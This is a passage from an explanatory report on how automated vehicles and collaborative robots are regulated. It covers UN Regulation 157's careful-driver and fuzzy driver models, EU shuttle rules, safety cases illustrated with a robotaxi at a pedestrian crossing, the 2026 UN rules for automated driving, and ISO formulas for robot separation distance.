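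The regulation contains three different ideas of a proper gap when both cars travel at 60 km/h. In the fuzzy model, the safe distance is 29.4 metres and the unsafe distance is 15.8. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which still uses this model as a benchmark, points out that the two-metre margin enters the calculation twice, so gentle braking begins at 31.4 metres. The following-distance table permits a gap of 26.7 metres, at which the fuzzy model would already be braking at about 1.4 m/s². The careful-driver model keeps a gap of 2 seconds, or 33.3 metres.

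### Which driver makes the better benchmark

The fuzzy model entered the regulation after its inventors at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, compared it with three alternatives in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022). The alternatives were the careful-driver model, a simulated driver that applies the cut-in formula, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance rules from the company Mobileye.

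Their data came from highD, a public collection of drone recordings of German motorways near Cologne. They picked the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. Every human driver in the recordings had avoided a crash, so a good benchmark should class all 99 as preventable. They also checked for needless braking, using 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in adjacent lanes throughout.

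| Model driver | How it brakes | Cut-ins wrongly classed as unpreventable (of 99) | Pairs with needless braking (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | Hard, once the other car is 0.3 m inside the lane | 14 | 0 |
| Careful-driver model | Hard, if the other car leaves the middle of its lane and a collision is under 2 s away | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | Hard, once the gaps ahead and to the side are both too short | 0 | 786 |
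| Fuzzy model | Gently at first, harder if a collision is imminent | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cases that the cut-in formula and the careful-driver model got wrong, no human driver had braked harder than 3 m/s², because the drivers had seen the other car coming and slowed down early. The formula and the model brake only in an emergency, when even full braking may be too late. When the simulation ends in a crash, the situation is classified as unpreventable and the regulation excuses a real car for crashing in it, so a benchmark that cannot anticipate sets a lenient standard.

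RSS does anticipate danger, but it wrongly brakes when the other car is close and drifting over slowly. A driver who kept going would be past before their paths crossed, but braking makes the cars collide. The fuzzy model's sideways check prevents this mistake.

The fuzzy model braked needlessly in 6.5 per cent of the pairs, but much more mildly than RSS. Real drivers slowed at some point in 78 per cent of the pairs, though often for reasons unconnected with the neighbouring car. An overcautious benchmark also does not require manufacturers to build overcautious cars, since they may use any control method that avoids the same crashes.

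Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, used the centre's published code to run the four driver models through a grid of invented cut-ins. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the careful-driver model crashed in 25.5 per cent of them, the cut-in formula in 14.9, the fuzzy model in 5.6 and RSS in 5.3. At 70 to 130 km/h the order was the same, with rates from 26.9 down to 10.4 per cent. The models that anticipate were again stricter benchmarks than those that do not. The careful-driver model did worse than the formula in this test but better on the German recordings, so the ranking of two benchmarks can depend on the mix of situations tested. Alms and his co-authors, who work at the German Aerospace Centre, added that even a simple real system could outperform some of the regulation's requirements, and wondered whether that was deliberate.

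### What the amendment changed

The original regulation applied only to passenger cars and only up to 60 km/h, roughly the speed of a traffic jam. The amended version, in force since January 2023, also covers vans, lorries and buses and raises the limit to 130 km/h. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop that it performs when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. At motorway speed, stopping in a live lane would itself be dangerous. (In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum also adopted a separate regulation, No. 185, for automated driving systems generally, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).)

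The amendment added the fuzzy model and kept the careful-driver model. Annex 3 states that "guidance can be taken" from the two and does not rank them. The models will give different results for some cut-ins, and a maker whose car crashes in one of these can cite the careful-driver model to call the crash unpreventable. Makers have to meet the stricter benchmark only if the approval authority requires it.

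The parameters also changed before they became law. In the published comparison, Mattas and his colleagues list 3 m/s² as the fuzzy model's comfortable braking, while the regulation sets it at 4 m/s². At a steady 60 km/h, this change reduces the distance at which gentle braking starts from about 43 metres to 31, so the regulation's model brakes later than the one in the comparison.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, later tested both Annex 3 models on 38 real near-crashes. The events came from a large American study that had fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In each event, another car had cut in and the volunteer had avoided a crash by braking. The researchers reconstructed the events on a computer, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model drive instead. If the volunteer had not reacted,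 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

The careful-driver model did not brake in four of the 38 events, none of which led to a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the human 27 times and crashed three times. Its median delay across those 34 events was half a second. In the three crashes, the other car had moved sideways quickly, and the model takes the same time to react however urgent the situation is. The fuzzy model braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by a median of 0.7 seconds across all 38, and never crashed. It once braked for a car two lanes away.

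The sample is small, covers only cut-ins and excludes events involving distraction. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers, or worse, than to careful ones. This strengthens the case against the careful-driver model, because a careful driver should have reacted sooner than they did, but the model reacted later. The German recordings support the same conclusion.

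The two studies differ more over the fuzzy model, whose early braking Mattas and colleagues treat as defensive driving and Olleja and colleagues consider oversensitive. Suppose a neighbouring car wobbles within its lane, then suddenly cuts in two seconds later. The fuzzy model may avoid a crash only because it had already slowed down for the wobble, which a careful person would have ignored. The regulation would then require a real system to avoid a crash that a careful person could not have avoided. That is a defect if the aim is to match a careful driver, but much less of one if the aim is to have fewer crashes than careful drivers do.

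### Numbers backed by a principle

European Union law for driverless vehicles combines numerical requirements with a general principle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers shuttles in a defined area, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated parking. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

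The numbers come as parameters for a minimum set of traffic scenarios. For cut-ins, the thresholds follow a close relative of the UN formula:

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here β is the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time braking takes to build up. For most vehicles β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. A speed difference of 10 m/s then gives 1.08 seconds, or 10.8 metres, so the requirement is a metre stricter than the UN's.

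If passengers are standing or not belted in, β drops to 2.4 m/s² because hard braking would throw them down the aisle. This raises the threshold to 2.24 seconds, or 22.4 metres. When a car cuts in at a distance between 10.8 and 22.4 metres, an ordinary vehicle must avoid hitting it, but a shuttle with standing passengers is not required to. The value of β therefore determines how the safety of people inside the shuttle is traded against that of people outside it.

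The same thresholds apply in all weather. On a slippery road where the tyres allow only 3 m/s² of deceleration, a vehicle would need about 19 metres to eliminate a speed difference of 10 m/s, but the threshold remains 10.8 metres. The maker can comply only by making the vehicle drive more slowly beforehand or by excluding such roads from its operational design domain.

A maker may depart from the listed parameters if it documents its own assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports this with data from vehicles in service. This resembles Britain's Approved Codes of Practice for workplace safety. The maker must also add scenarios for foreseeable dangers that the list omits.

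A footnote quantifies the principle by suggesting a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Mattas and colleagues cite a figure of one fatal crash per 3.4 million hours for human drivers, so the European limit is roughly three times as strict, although it counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running ten hours a day would take nearly three years to reach ten million hours. An authority that has to decide before the first shuttle carries passengers cannot wait for that record, so in practice it relies on the scenarios and the maker's documents.

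The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since moved the rules for automated parking from numbers back towards a goal. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and replaces the cut-in thresholds with a duty to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything cutting in, crossing or standing in the vehicle's path. That duty is more realistic at parking speeds. With the Commission's values for braking and delay, a car stops in 1.3 metres at 10 km/h but needs nearly 8 metres at 30 km/h, and a child can step out from behind a pillar closer than that. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, so it will have to decide how suddenly a child may appear in them. In exchange for the added requirements, the Commission lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for cars with automated parking.

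### Choices hidden in a number

Anyone who writes or judges a numerical requirement can use these questions to find the decisions behind it.

- Whose driving is the benchmark? The UN regulation defines unreasonable risk against a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, while the EU definition mentions only a manually driven one. All manual driving includes the drunk and the exhausted, so the EU wording sets a lower bar if a maker reads it literally. Annex 3 of the UN regulation also concedes that a machine may be able to prevent some crashes that its human benchmark cannot.

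- Which situations count, and who described them? Driver models deal with "preventable", but somebody also has to decide what is "foreseeable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes to derive ranges for speeds, distances and braking from data. Very rare combinations would then fall outside the requirement, and someone has to choose how rare is too rare. The description of a scenario matters as well. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) runs the same four model drivers to show that the choice of parameters influences the assessment, and that the influence depends on the system under test.

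- Where does the threshold come from, and which way does it err? Olleja and colleagues note that the UN regulation gives no sources for the careful-driver model's values, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background. A drafter should recalculate the result with each value slightly higher and slightly lower. Raising the assumed delay or lowering the assumed braking makes the cut-in requirement weaker, even though both changes look like caution.

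- What lies outside the test? The model drivers can brake but not steer around an obstacle. Their standard braking figures assume a road with full grip. They also receive the exact position of every other vehicle, so they cannot show what happens when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. For dangers like that one, the UN regulation relies on the maker's documents, an audit of its development process, and spot checks by the authority.

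## Requiring evidence of safety instead of a fixed test

A carmaker cannot prove mathematically that a camera will never mistake a white lorry for the sky. It can only gather evidence that such mistakes are rare and that the car copes with them, then use a safety case to persuade someone else that the evidence is good enough. British regulators made the method familiar in the 1990s, when they began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

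The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, which is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, driving logs or calculations. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. This connection is rarely obvious. For example, a brake test on a dry track supports a claim about wet streets only if the writer explains how the results apply there. Assumptions are what the argument relies on without proof. Someone who did not write the case then checks it for claims without evidence, assumptions that won't hold and dangers that nobody mentioned.

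### A pedestrian crossing as an example

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis at up to 40 km/h in a city where many pedestrian crossings have no traffic lights. Its main claim is that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk to people using these crossings. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the company splits it into smaller ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
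|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects anyone on the crossing, or about to step onto it, from 30 metres away | 3,000 trials on tracks and streets without a miss | The trials resemble the city's crossings |
| Once it has detected someone, it stops before the crossing | Brake tests showing a delay of 0.5 seconds, then braking at 5 m/s² | The road is dry |
| If the camera misses someone, the laser scanner does not | Each sensor misses 1 person in 1,000 | The sensors fail for unrelated reasons |
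| The company finds out when something goes wrong | A procedure for reviewing every hard stop near a crossing | Dangerous events involve a hard stop |

Part of the argument for the main claim is a calculation of stopping distance. At 40 km/h, the taxi travels 5.6 metres during the delay and 12.3 metres while braking, so it needs 17.9 metres to stop. If it detects people from 30 metres away, it has 12 metres to spare.

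Braking is the easiest part of the safety case to challenge. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the taxi needs 26.1 metres to stop, which leaves less than 4 metres before the crossing. On packed snow that allows 2 m/s², it needs 36.4 metres and slides across the crossing. The company has to exclude snow from the operational design domain or show that the taxi slows down for it.

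When n independent trials produce no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 trials without a miss, that limit is 1 in 1,000. If the fleet meets 10,000 people at crossings every day, the evidence doesn't rule out ten misses a day. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 11 million trials. A miss at 30 metres need not end in a collision, since the taxi may still see the person at 20 metres and stop on a dry road. But the company's safety case contains no evidence about late detection, which it would need to support that argument.

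The company's claim about two sensors depends on their failures being unrelated. If each sensor misses 1 person in 1,000, multiplying the rates means that both miss the same person 1 time in a million. But heavy rain can blind a camera and a laser scanner together. If the scanner misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the company claimed.

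The review procedure also has a gap. A taxi that never detects the pedestrian does not brake, so the most dangerous event would not trigger a review.

A good reviewer would also look for what the table omits, such as a child who steps out from behind a parked van. No sensor can detect the child from 30 metres away. If the child appears when the taxi is 5 metres from the crossing, the taxi can stop in time only if it has already slowed to 18 km/h. The company would have to add a claim that the taxi slows whenever something blocks its view of the kerb, and find evidence for it. Such an omission is hard to catch because every statement in the document may be true.

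### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases are now central to the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, voted for two texts with shared technical content. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including systems that may hand control back to a person in the car.

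The texts differ in legal force, as the law firm Covington explains in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement that the European Union, Japan and South Korea apply. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals.

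The vote itself established the Global Technical Regulation, under the procedure described in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. It will fail only if more than a fifth of the parties object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* counts 62 parties, so 13 would have to object. More than half of the 62 voted in June, and none voted against. A UN official expects the Regulation to enter into force in January 2027, so the forecast of "roughly one month" in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* does not fit Regulation 185.

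Both new rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to create no unreasonable risk, and then set duties for the manufacturer. UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, starts with almost the same wording but follows it with formulas.

The maker must first run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from early design until the last vehicle leaves the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft that went to the vote, notes that the system includes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. American meat processors have been subject to this kind of management-based requirement since 1996.

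The maker must then test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Simulation can cover millions of situations cheaply, but its results are only as good as its models of rain, pedestrians and other conditions. Track tests use a real vehicle under controlled conditions, and road tests expose it to unplanned events. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the maker to document each simulation tool's purpose and limits. The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance would let it choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or beyond the operational design domain, so that a maker can't prepare only for the easy cases.

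The safety case brings all this together, and the authority or an assessor reviews it. After approval, the maker has to monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to correct its hazard analysis. Each vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-relevant data, protected against tampering. In the crossing example, an investigator could use the recorder to see how fast the taxi was going and whether it detected the child.

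### Duties without numbers

The duties that describe how the automated driving system (ADS) must drive are short. According to Sidley, the draft stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft and no obligation to use any particular technology.

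The rules contain few numbers. Final amendments require recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. They also set a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex table that refers to the "mitigated risk condition", the state to which the system brings the vehicle when it cannot continue, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Neither number sets a following distance or a pass mark for avoiding a crash. The omission was deliberate, and in the forum's record, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass and fail criteria.

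Much of the remaining work is deciding what terms such as "cause a collision" mean. Under a clarification proposed in May by SAE, an engineering association, a maker whose vehicle crashes during testing would have to analyse the root cause and, if the system played a part, show before approval how it has dealt with that cause. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable and others are caused by other people. That is reasonable, but it would leave the maker to argue after each crash that its vehicle was not to blame.

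Experts also discussed whether "other road users" should include animals, as the group Sentient Futures had proposed. Some wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Britain asked to change the guidance on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic so that it would not rule out ordinary acts such as joining a motorway, where other drivers have to adjust their speed.

Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each maker likewise explains how it interprets and applies the phrase "competent and careful human driver", and no approach is presumed better than another. Under Regulation 157, a maker can at least consult two published driver models. The models give different results for some cut-ins, but anyone can run them and see where they differ. Under Regulation 185, one maker could compare its vehicle with a simulated driver while another used crash statistics for a chosen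 group of motorists, and an authority might find it hard to tell which vehicle was safer.

The guidance creates no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date, about two months after the Regulation should enter into force. In September 2026 Britain pointed out, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An approval authority could take such a gap to mean that it may skip the check or that it must devise one.

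The European Union had already combined the two methods in its regulation for driverless shuttles. According to a recital published by EUR-Lex, automated driving is so complex that the tests need to be supplemented by documents from the maker. The UN rules instead rely mainly on the documents and use tests to confirm them.

### Why American law resists the safety case

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation but would have trouble turning it into a federal vehicle standard. The 1966 vehicle safety law requires every such standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". A federal appeals court interpreted the last phrase in 1972, in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*.

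The Department had required cars to protect their occupants in a crash without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant airbags. Engineers would test a car by crashing it into a barrier and measuring the forces on dummies inside. The manufacturers showed that the Department had specified the dummy too loosely. Two dummies could meet the specification but have necks of different stiffness, so the same car might pass with one and fail with the other.

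The court agreed with the manufacturers on this point. It held that an objective test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than opinion. It did not object to the goal or to the Department's demand for technology that manufacturers had not yet perfected, but it sent the standard back for a better description of the dummy.

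A safety case fails this test almost by definition. Two competent reviewers can read the argument about the pedestrian crossing and disagree about whether 3,000 trials are enough, and no instrument reading can settle it. Self-certification makes this worse, because an American maker would have to certify that its own argument is convincing. If NHTSA later disagreed, the dispute would be between two opinions, which is what the court wanted to prevent.

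NHTSA could try to avoid the problem by requiring every maker to hold a safety case with certain chapters, since an inspector can check objectively whether a chapter exists. But a maker could then meet the requirement with a bad safety case, much as a Massachusetts firm can comply with the toxics law by writing a plan and never carrying it out.

The objectivity requirement also makes sense because it lets a manufacturer find out whether a car is legal before selling it and keeps officials from punishing a company on a subjective judgment alone. But it limits federal standards to what people have learned to measure. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) acknowledged that the agency's notices had until then dealt more with vehicle design, such as the absence of manual controls, than with how well the automated system performs.

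NHTSA has therefore looked for places outside the binding standards where a safety case could fit. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, with independent assessment of participating companies and regular reporting (Federal Register, 2025). In July 2026 it began collecting comments, due by July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but they expect the text to influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence. NHTSA can still act after the fact through recalls.

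### Traffic rules in China, a good driver in Britain

China also voted for the Global Technical Regulation and intends to make its national version more detailed. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that mandatory national standards will add technical requirements for systems that drive themselves under some conditions, and rules on training and informing users. A Chinese delegate had already told the UN working group in January that the national text would contain "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

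A test method from a research institute under China's Ministry of Public Security suggests what such detail can look like. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) describes how the institute divided driving into 12 core tasks and wrote 398 criteria for judging whether an automated vehicle obeys the traffic rules. Testers apply the criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. China has used the method in its pilot project for cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over.

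For the pedestrian crossing, one criterion might be whether the taxi stops before the line when somebody is on the crossing. A tester can answer yes or no, and another tester would probably give the same answer. Such a criterion comes much closer to the American idea of objectivity than a safety case does. It also makes it possible to compare manufacturers, which is not an aim of the UN rules.

However, the method measures compliance with traffic law, and safety requires more than that. A taxi that passes the hidden child at the speed limit may satisfy every rule about crossings until the child steps out. Some traffic rules are also vague, so whoever wrote the criteria must have settled many questions that the law leaves to a driver's judgement. The criteria are useful as evidence within a safety case, and China seems to be moving towards combining the two, since its national standards will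 build on the UN text.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle drives itself safely enough. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The wording sets a higher bar than the average driver. It also resembles the British law on dangerous and careless driving, which compares the accused with a "competent and careful driver". Courts have made that comparison for decades, but they use it to judge what one person did on one occasion. A minister who uses it to authorise a fleet has to decide how many collisions a careful and competent driver would have in a million journeys, a figure that can't be found in criminal cases.

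The Statement is supposed to supply the missing detail, but progress has been slow. The Department for Transport asked the public for evidence on its content in June 2025. More than a year later, in *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) described the Act's secondary legislation, guidance and procedures for authorisation and monitoring as still to come. He expects the UN rules to inform the technical side of British approval, while the Act governs authorisation and supervision on the road.

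### The maker as its own advocate

The oldest complaint about safety cases is that the company with the most to gain writes them. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the aircraft where the two should have been kept apart. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod that failed to address this danger.

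Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed the work over, more than 40 per cent of the hazards it had identified were still open, and neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser stopped the handover. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake after a million uneventful journeys.

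Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but to have the people responsible for an aircraft write shorter ones themselves instead of buying them from contractors. He proposed the name "risk case" so that the writers would look for danger. Defenders of the method add that the maker has to write the case because nobody else knows the system well enough. Makers can also act in their own interest under fixed tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The UN rules address this with outside audits, confirmatory tests and reports from the road, which give the authority some information that the maker did not select.

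Mutual recognition weakens that protection. A car approved under Regulation 185 in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, so the least demanding authority could set the level for all of them. This closely resembles New Zealand's leaky buildings problem, where some builders relied on lenient private certifiers. The forum has set up workshops, running until November 2028, in which authorities compare how they apply the rules. These workshops can reveal differences but have no power to overturn an approval.

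### Reviewers who know less than the maker

An approval authority needs people who understand statistics, sensors and software well enough to find hazards the maker missed, such as a parked van. Makers compete for the same specialists and pay them more. The authorities also have little practice with the new documents, because no car has yet received approval under Regulation 185.

The technology is also becoming harder to examine. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to steer. A reviewer can examine the detection and braking claims in the pedestrian crossing table separately, but an end-to-end model may have no identifiable step at which it "detects" a person. Among the consequences Japan's paper lists are that it is hard to see how the model reaches its decisions,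 to reproduce its behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident. Developers of general-purpose AI models have the same difficulty when they write safety cases.

One reply is that a fixed test needs expertise too. Someone had to choose the braking values in Regulation 157, and any mistakes they made apply to every car until the next amendment. A reviewer can at least object to a weak argument in the case under review. Reviewers also don't need to know as much as the manufacturer, because the manufacturer carries the burden of proof. An official who can't follow the argument for an end-to-end system is entitled to refuse approval until the manufacturer produces evidence that someone outside the company can check. This reply holds only if the authority is willing to refuse approval to a large manufacturer that has a launch date to meet.

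### Measuring what is easy

Even an honest maker and a capable reviewer can end up discussing whatever they have data on. In 2014, Andrew Rae, John McDermid and two other safety researchers described the general problem as "probative blindness", meaning safety work that increases people's confidence without adding much to their knowledge of the real risk. If the van is the real danger at the crossing, a thick folder of brake tests can have this effect.

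Safety performance indicators, which a company measures while its vehicles are in service, carry the same risk. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that might give warning before anybody gets hurt. The research used American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead performed best, with a score of 0.883, which means it would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

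Measures such as the distance a taxi keeps from the vehicle ahead give useful warnings when a fleet has had too few crashes to calculate a reliable crash rate. But following distance does not show whether a taxi notices children, and a company that had to report it every month might improve that figure before improving safety.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation in Brussels, has worked on a similar weakness in the rules for handing control back to a person. The system may hand back control only if the person is "suitably engaged", and one sign of this is where they are looking. A camera can easily measure gaze, but someone with a laptop on their knees can look through the windscreen without knowing what the traffic is doing.

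In September 2026 the Council and four governments proposed two further conditions. The person would have to be able to reach the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. A companion proposal would make the car suspend any film or game it had allowed only because it was driving itself.

The proposals address the objection by making the requirement more precise where experience shows that vague wording leads to weak measurement. The Council has already had a small success with an earlier amendment it backed, which the drafting group accepted along with guidance that divides the driver's view into zones, such as the mirrors, the side windows and the instruments. The new proposals go to a second drafting group, which first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments.

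## Leaving the details to technical standards

Governments vote on the UN's vehicle rules, which carmakers and campaigners help to draft. For robots and most other machines sold in Europe, legislators set only the goals and leave the numbers to private standards bodies. The European Union has worked this way since 1985. Its product laws state "essential requirements", and CEN, CENELEC (for electrical equipment) and ETSI (for telecommunications) write the technical details.

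In February 2026 the European Commission explained the method to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In outline, it works like this:

1. The European Parliament and the member states pass a law containing the essential requirements.
2. The Commission asks one or more of the three bodies for standards that spell the requirements out.
3. A committee of experts drafts each standard, and national standards bodies vote on it.
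4. The Commission checks the result against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A maker who follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the product breaks the law has to show why.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. As with Britain's Approved Codes of Practice, a maker may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, such as with its own tests or a safety case. That usually costs more, because the maker has to persuade an inspector that the product complies instead of relying on the presumption.

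If a cited standard turns out to be inadequate, a national government or the European Parliament can object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

In James Elliott Construction (2016), a case about an Irish builder's claim against a supplier of crushed stone, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must closely monitor how the standards bodies produce them. The Commission accepts this duty but says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements and the bodies followed the proper procedure.

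### A robot arm in a packing hall

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to lift boxes onto a conveyor while people work nearby. The relevant law is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires makers to design moving parts to prevent contact that could cause accidents, and to fit guards or protective devices where a risk remains. An engineer can't tell from this how close a person may come to the arm.

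The first standard to consult is ISO 12100, which applies to all machinery. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, summarise its three steps. The maker first removes hazards through design, for instance by choosing a weaker motor, then adds protective devices for the hazards that remain, and finally warns users about any remaining risk. A warning sign is acceptable only where the first two steps cannot adequately address the hazard.

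ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its first part deals with the robot itself, and its second part deals with the whole installation, including the gripper, the load and the surrounding space. For years, engineers took the numerical limits for robots that share space with people from a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. As a technical specification, it ranked below a full standard and gave no presumption of conformity. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes its main contents, but a maker who wants the presumption still has to check which edition the Official Journal cites.

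One permitted method is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop before anybody reaches it. The protective separation distance is

S = v(T + U) + wT + B + C + Z

Here v is the person's speed towards the robot and w is the robot's speed towards the person. T is the time the sensor and controller take to react, and U is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while stopping. C allows for an arm or hand that gets past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

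In this example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s stops in 0.3 seconds. If the robot brakes evenly, its average speed while stopping is 0.5 m/s, so B is 0.15 metres. The two allowances in the table are invented.

| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
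| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Measurement error | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| Total | 1.10 m | 1.62 m |

Every extra tenth of a second in the sensor's response adds 26 centimetres to the clearance needed around the moving gripper, because the person and the robot are approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. The slower sensor more than doubles the floor area that has to stay clear, from 3.8 to 8.2 square metres.

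The robot formula uses the delay of the actual machine, whereas the UN's cut-in formula for cars assumes a fixed delay. A manufacturer with a slow sensor therefore has to give up floor space or buy a faster sensor.

The allowances can matter more than the speeds. A laser scanner mounted near the floor detects ankles, so a person standing outside the monitored area can lean in with an outstretched arm undetected. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on positioning such sensors, set the allowance at 1.2 metres minus 0.4 times the height of the beam. For a beam 20 centimetres above the floor, the allowance is 1.12 metres instead of 0.15, which raises the total with the fast sensor from 1.10 metres to 2.07.

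Someone also had to decide how fast to assume people move, and chose 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. A worker running at 3 m/s needs 1.66 metres of separation with the fast sensor, so a robot that starts to brake at 1.10 metres would still be moving when the worker reached it. The installer has to prevent running or calculate the separation using a higher speed.

### Allowing contact but limiting the force

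Keeping everyone more than a metre away is impractical if a person has to hand parts to the robot. The alternative is to let the robot touch people but limit the force. ISO/TS 15066 set limits for different parts of the body, based largely on experiments at the University of Mainz that measured when pressure began to hurt adult volunteers. The limit for a steady force was 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face. A brief impact could reach twice the steady limit on most of the body, but not on the head.

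An engineer can turn the force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. The energy of the collision is ½mv², where v is the closing speed and m combines the two masses:

m = 1 / (1/person's mass + 1/robot's mass)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has stored F²/2k of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives

v = F / √(mk)

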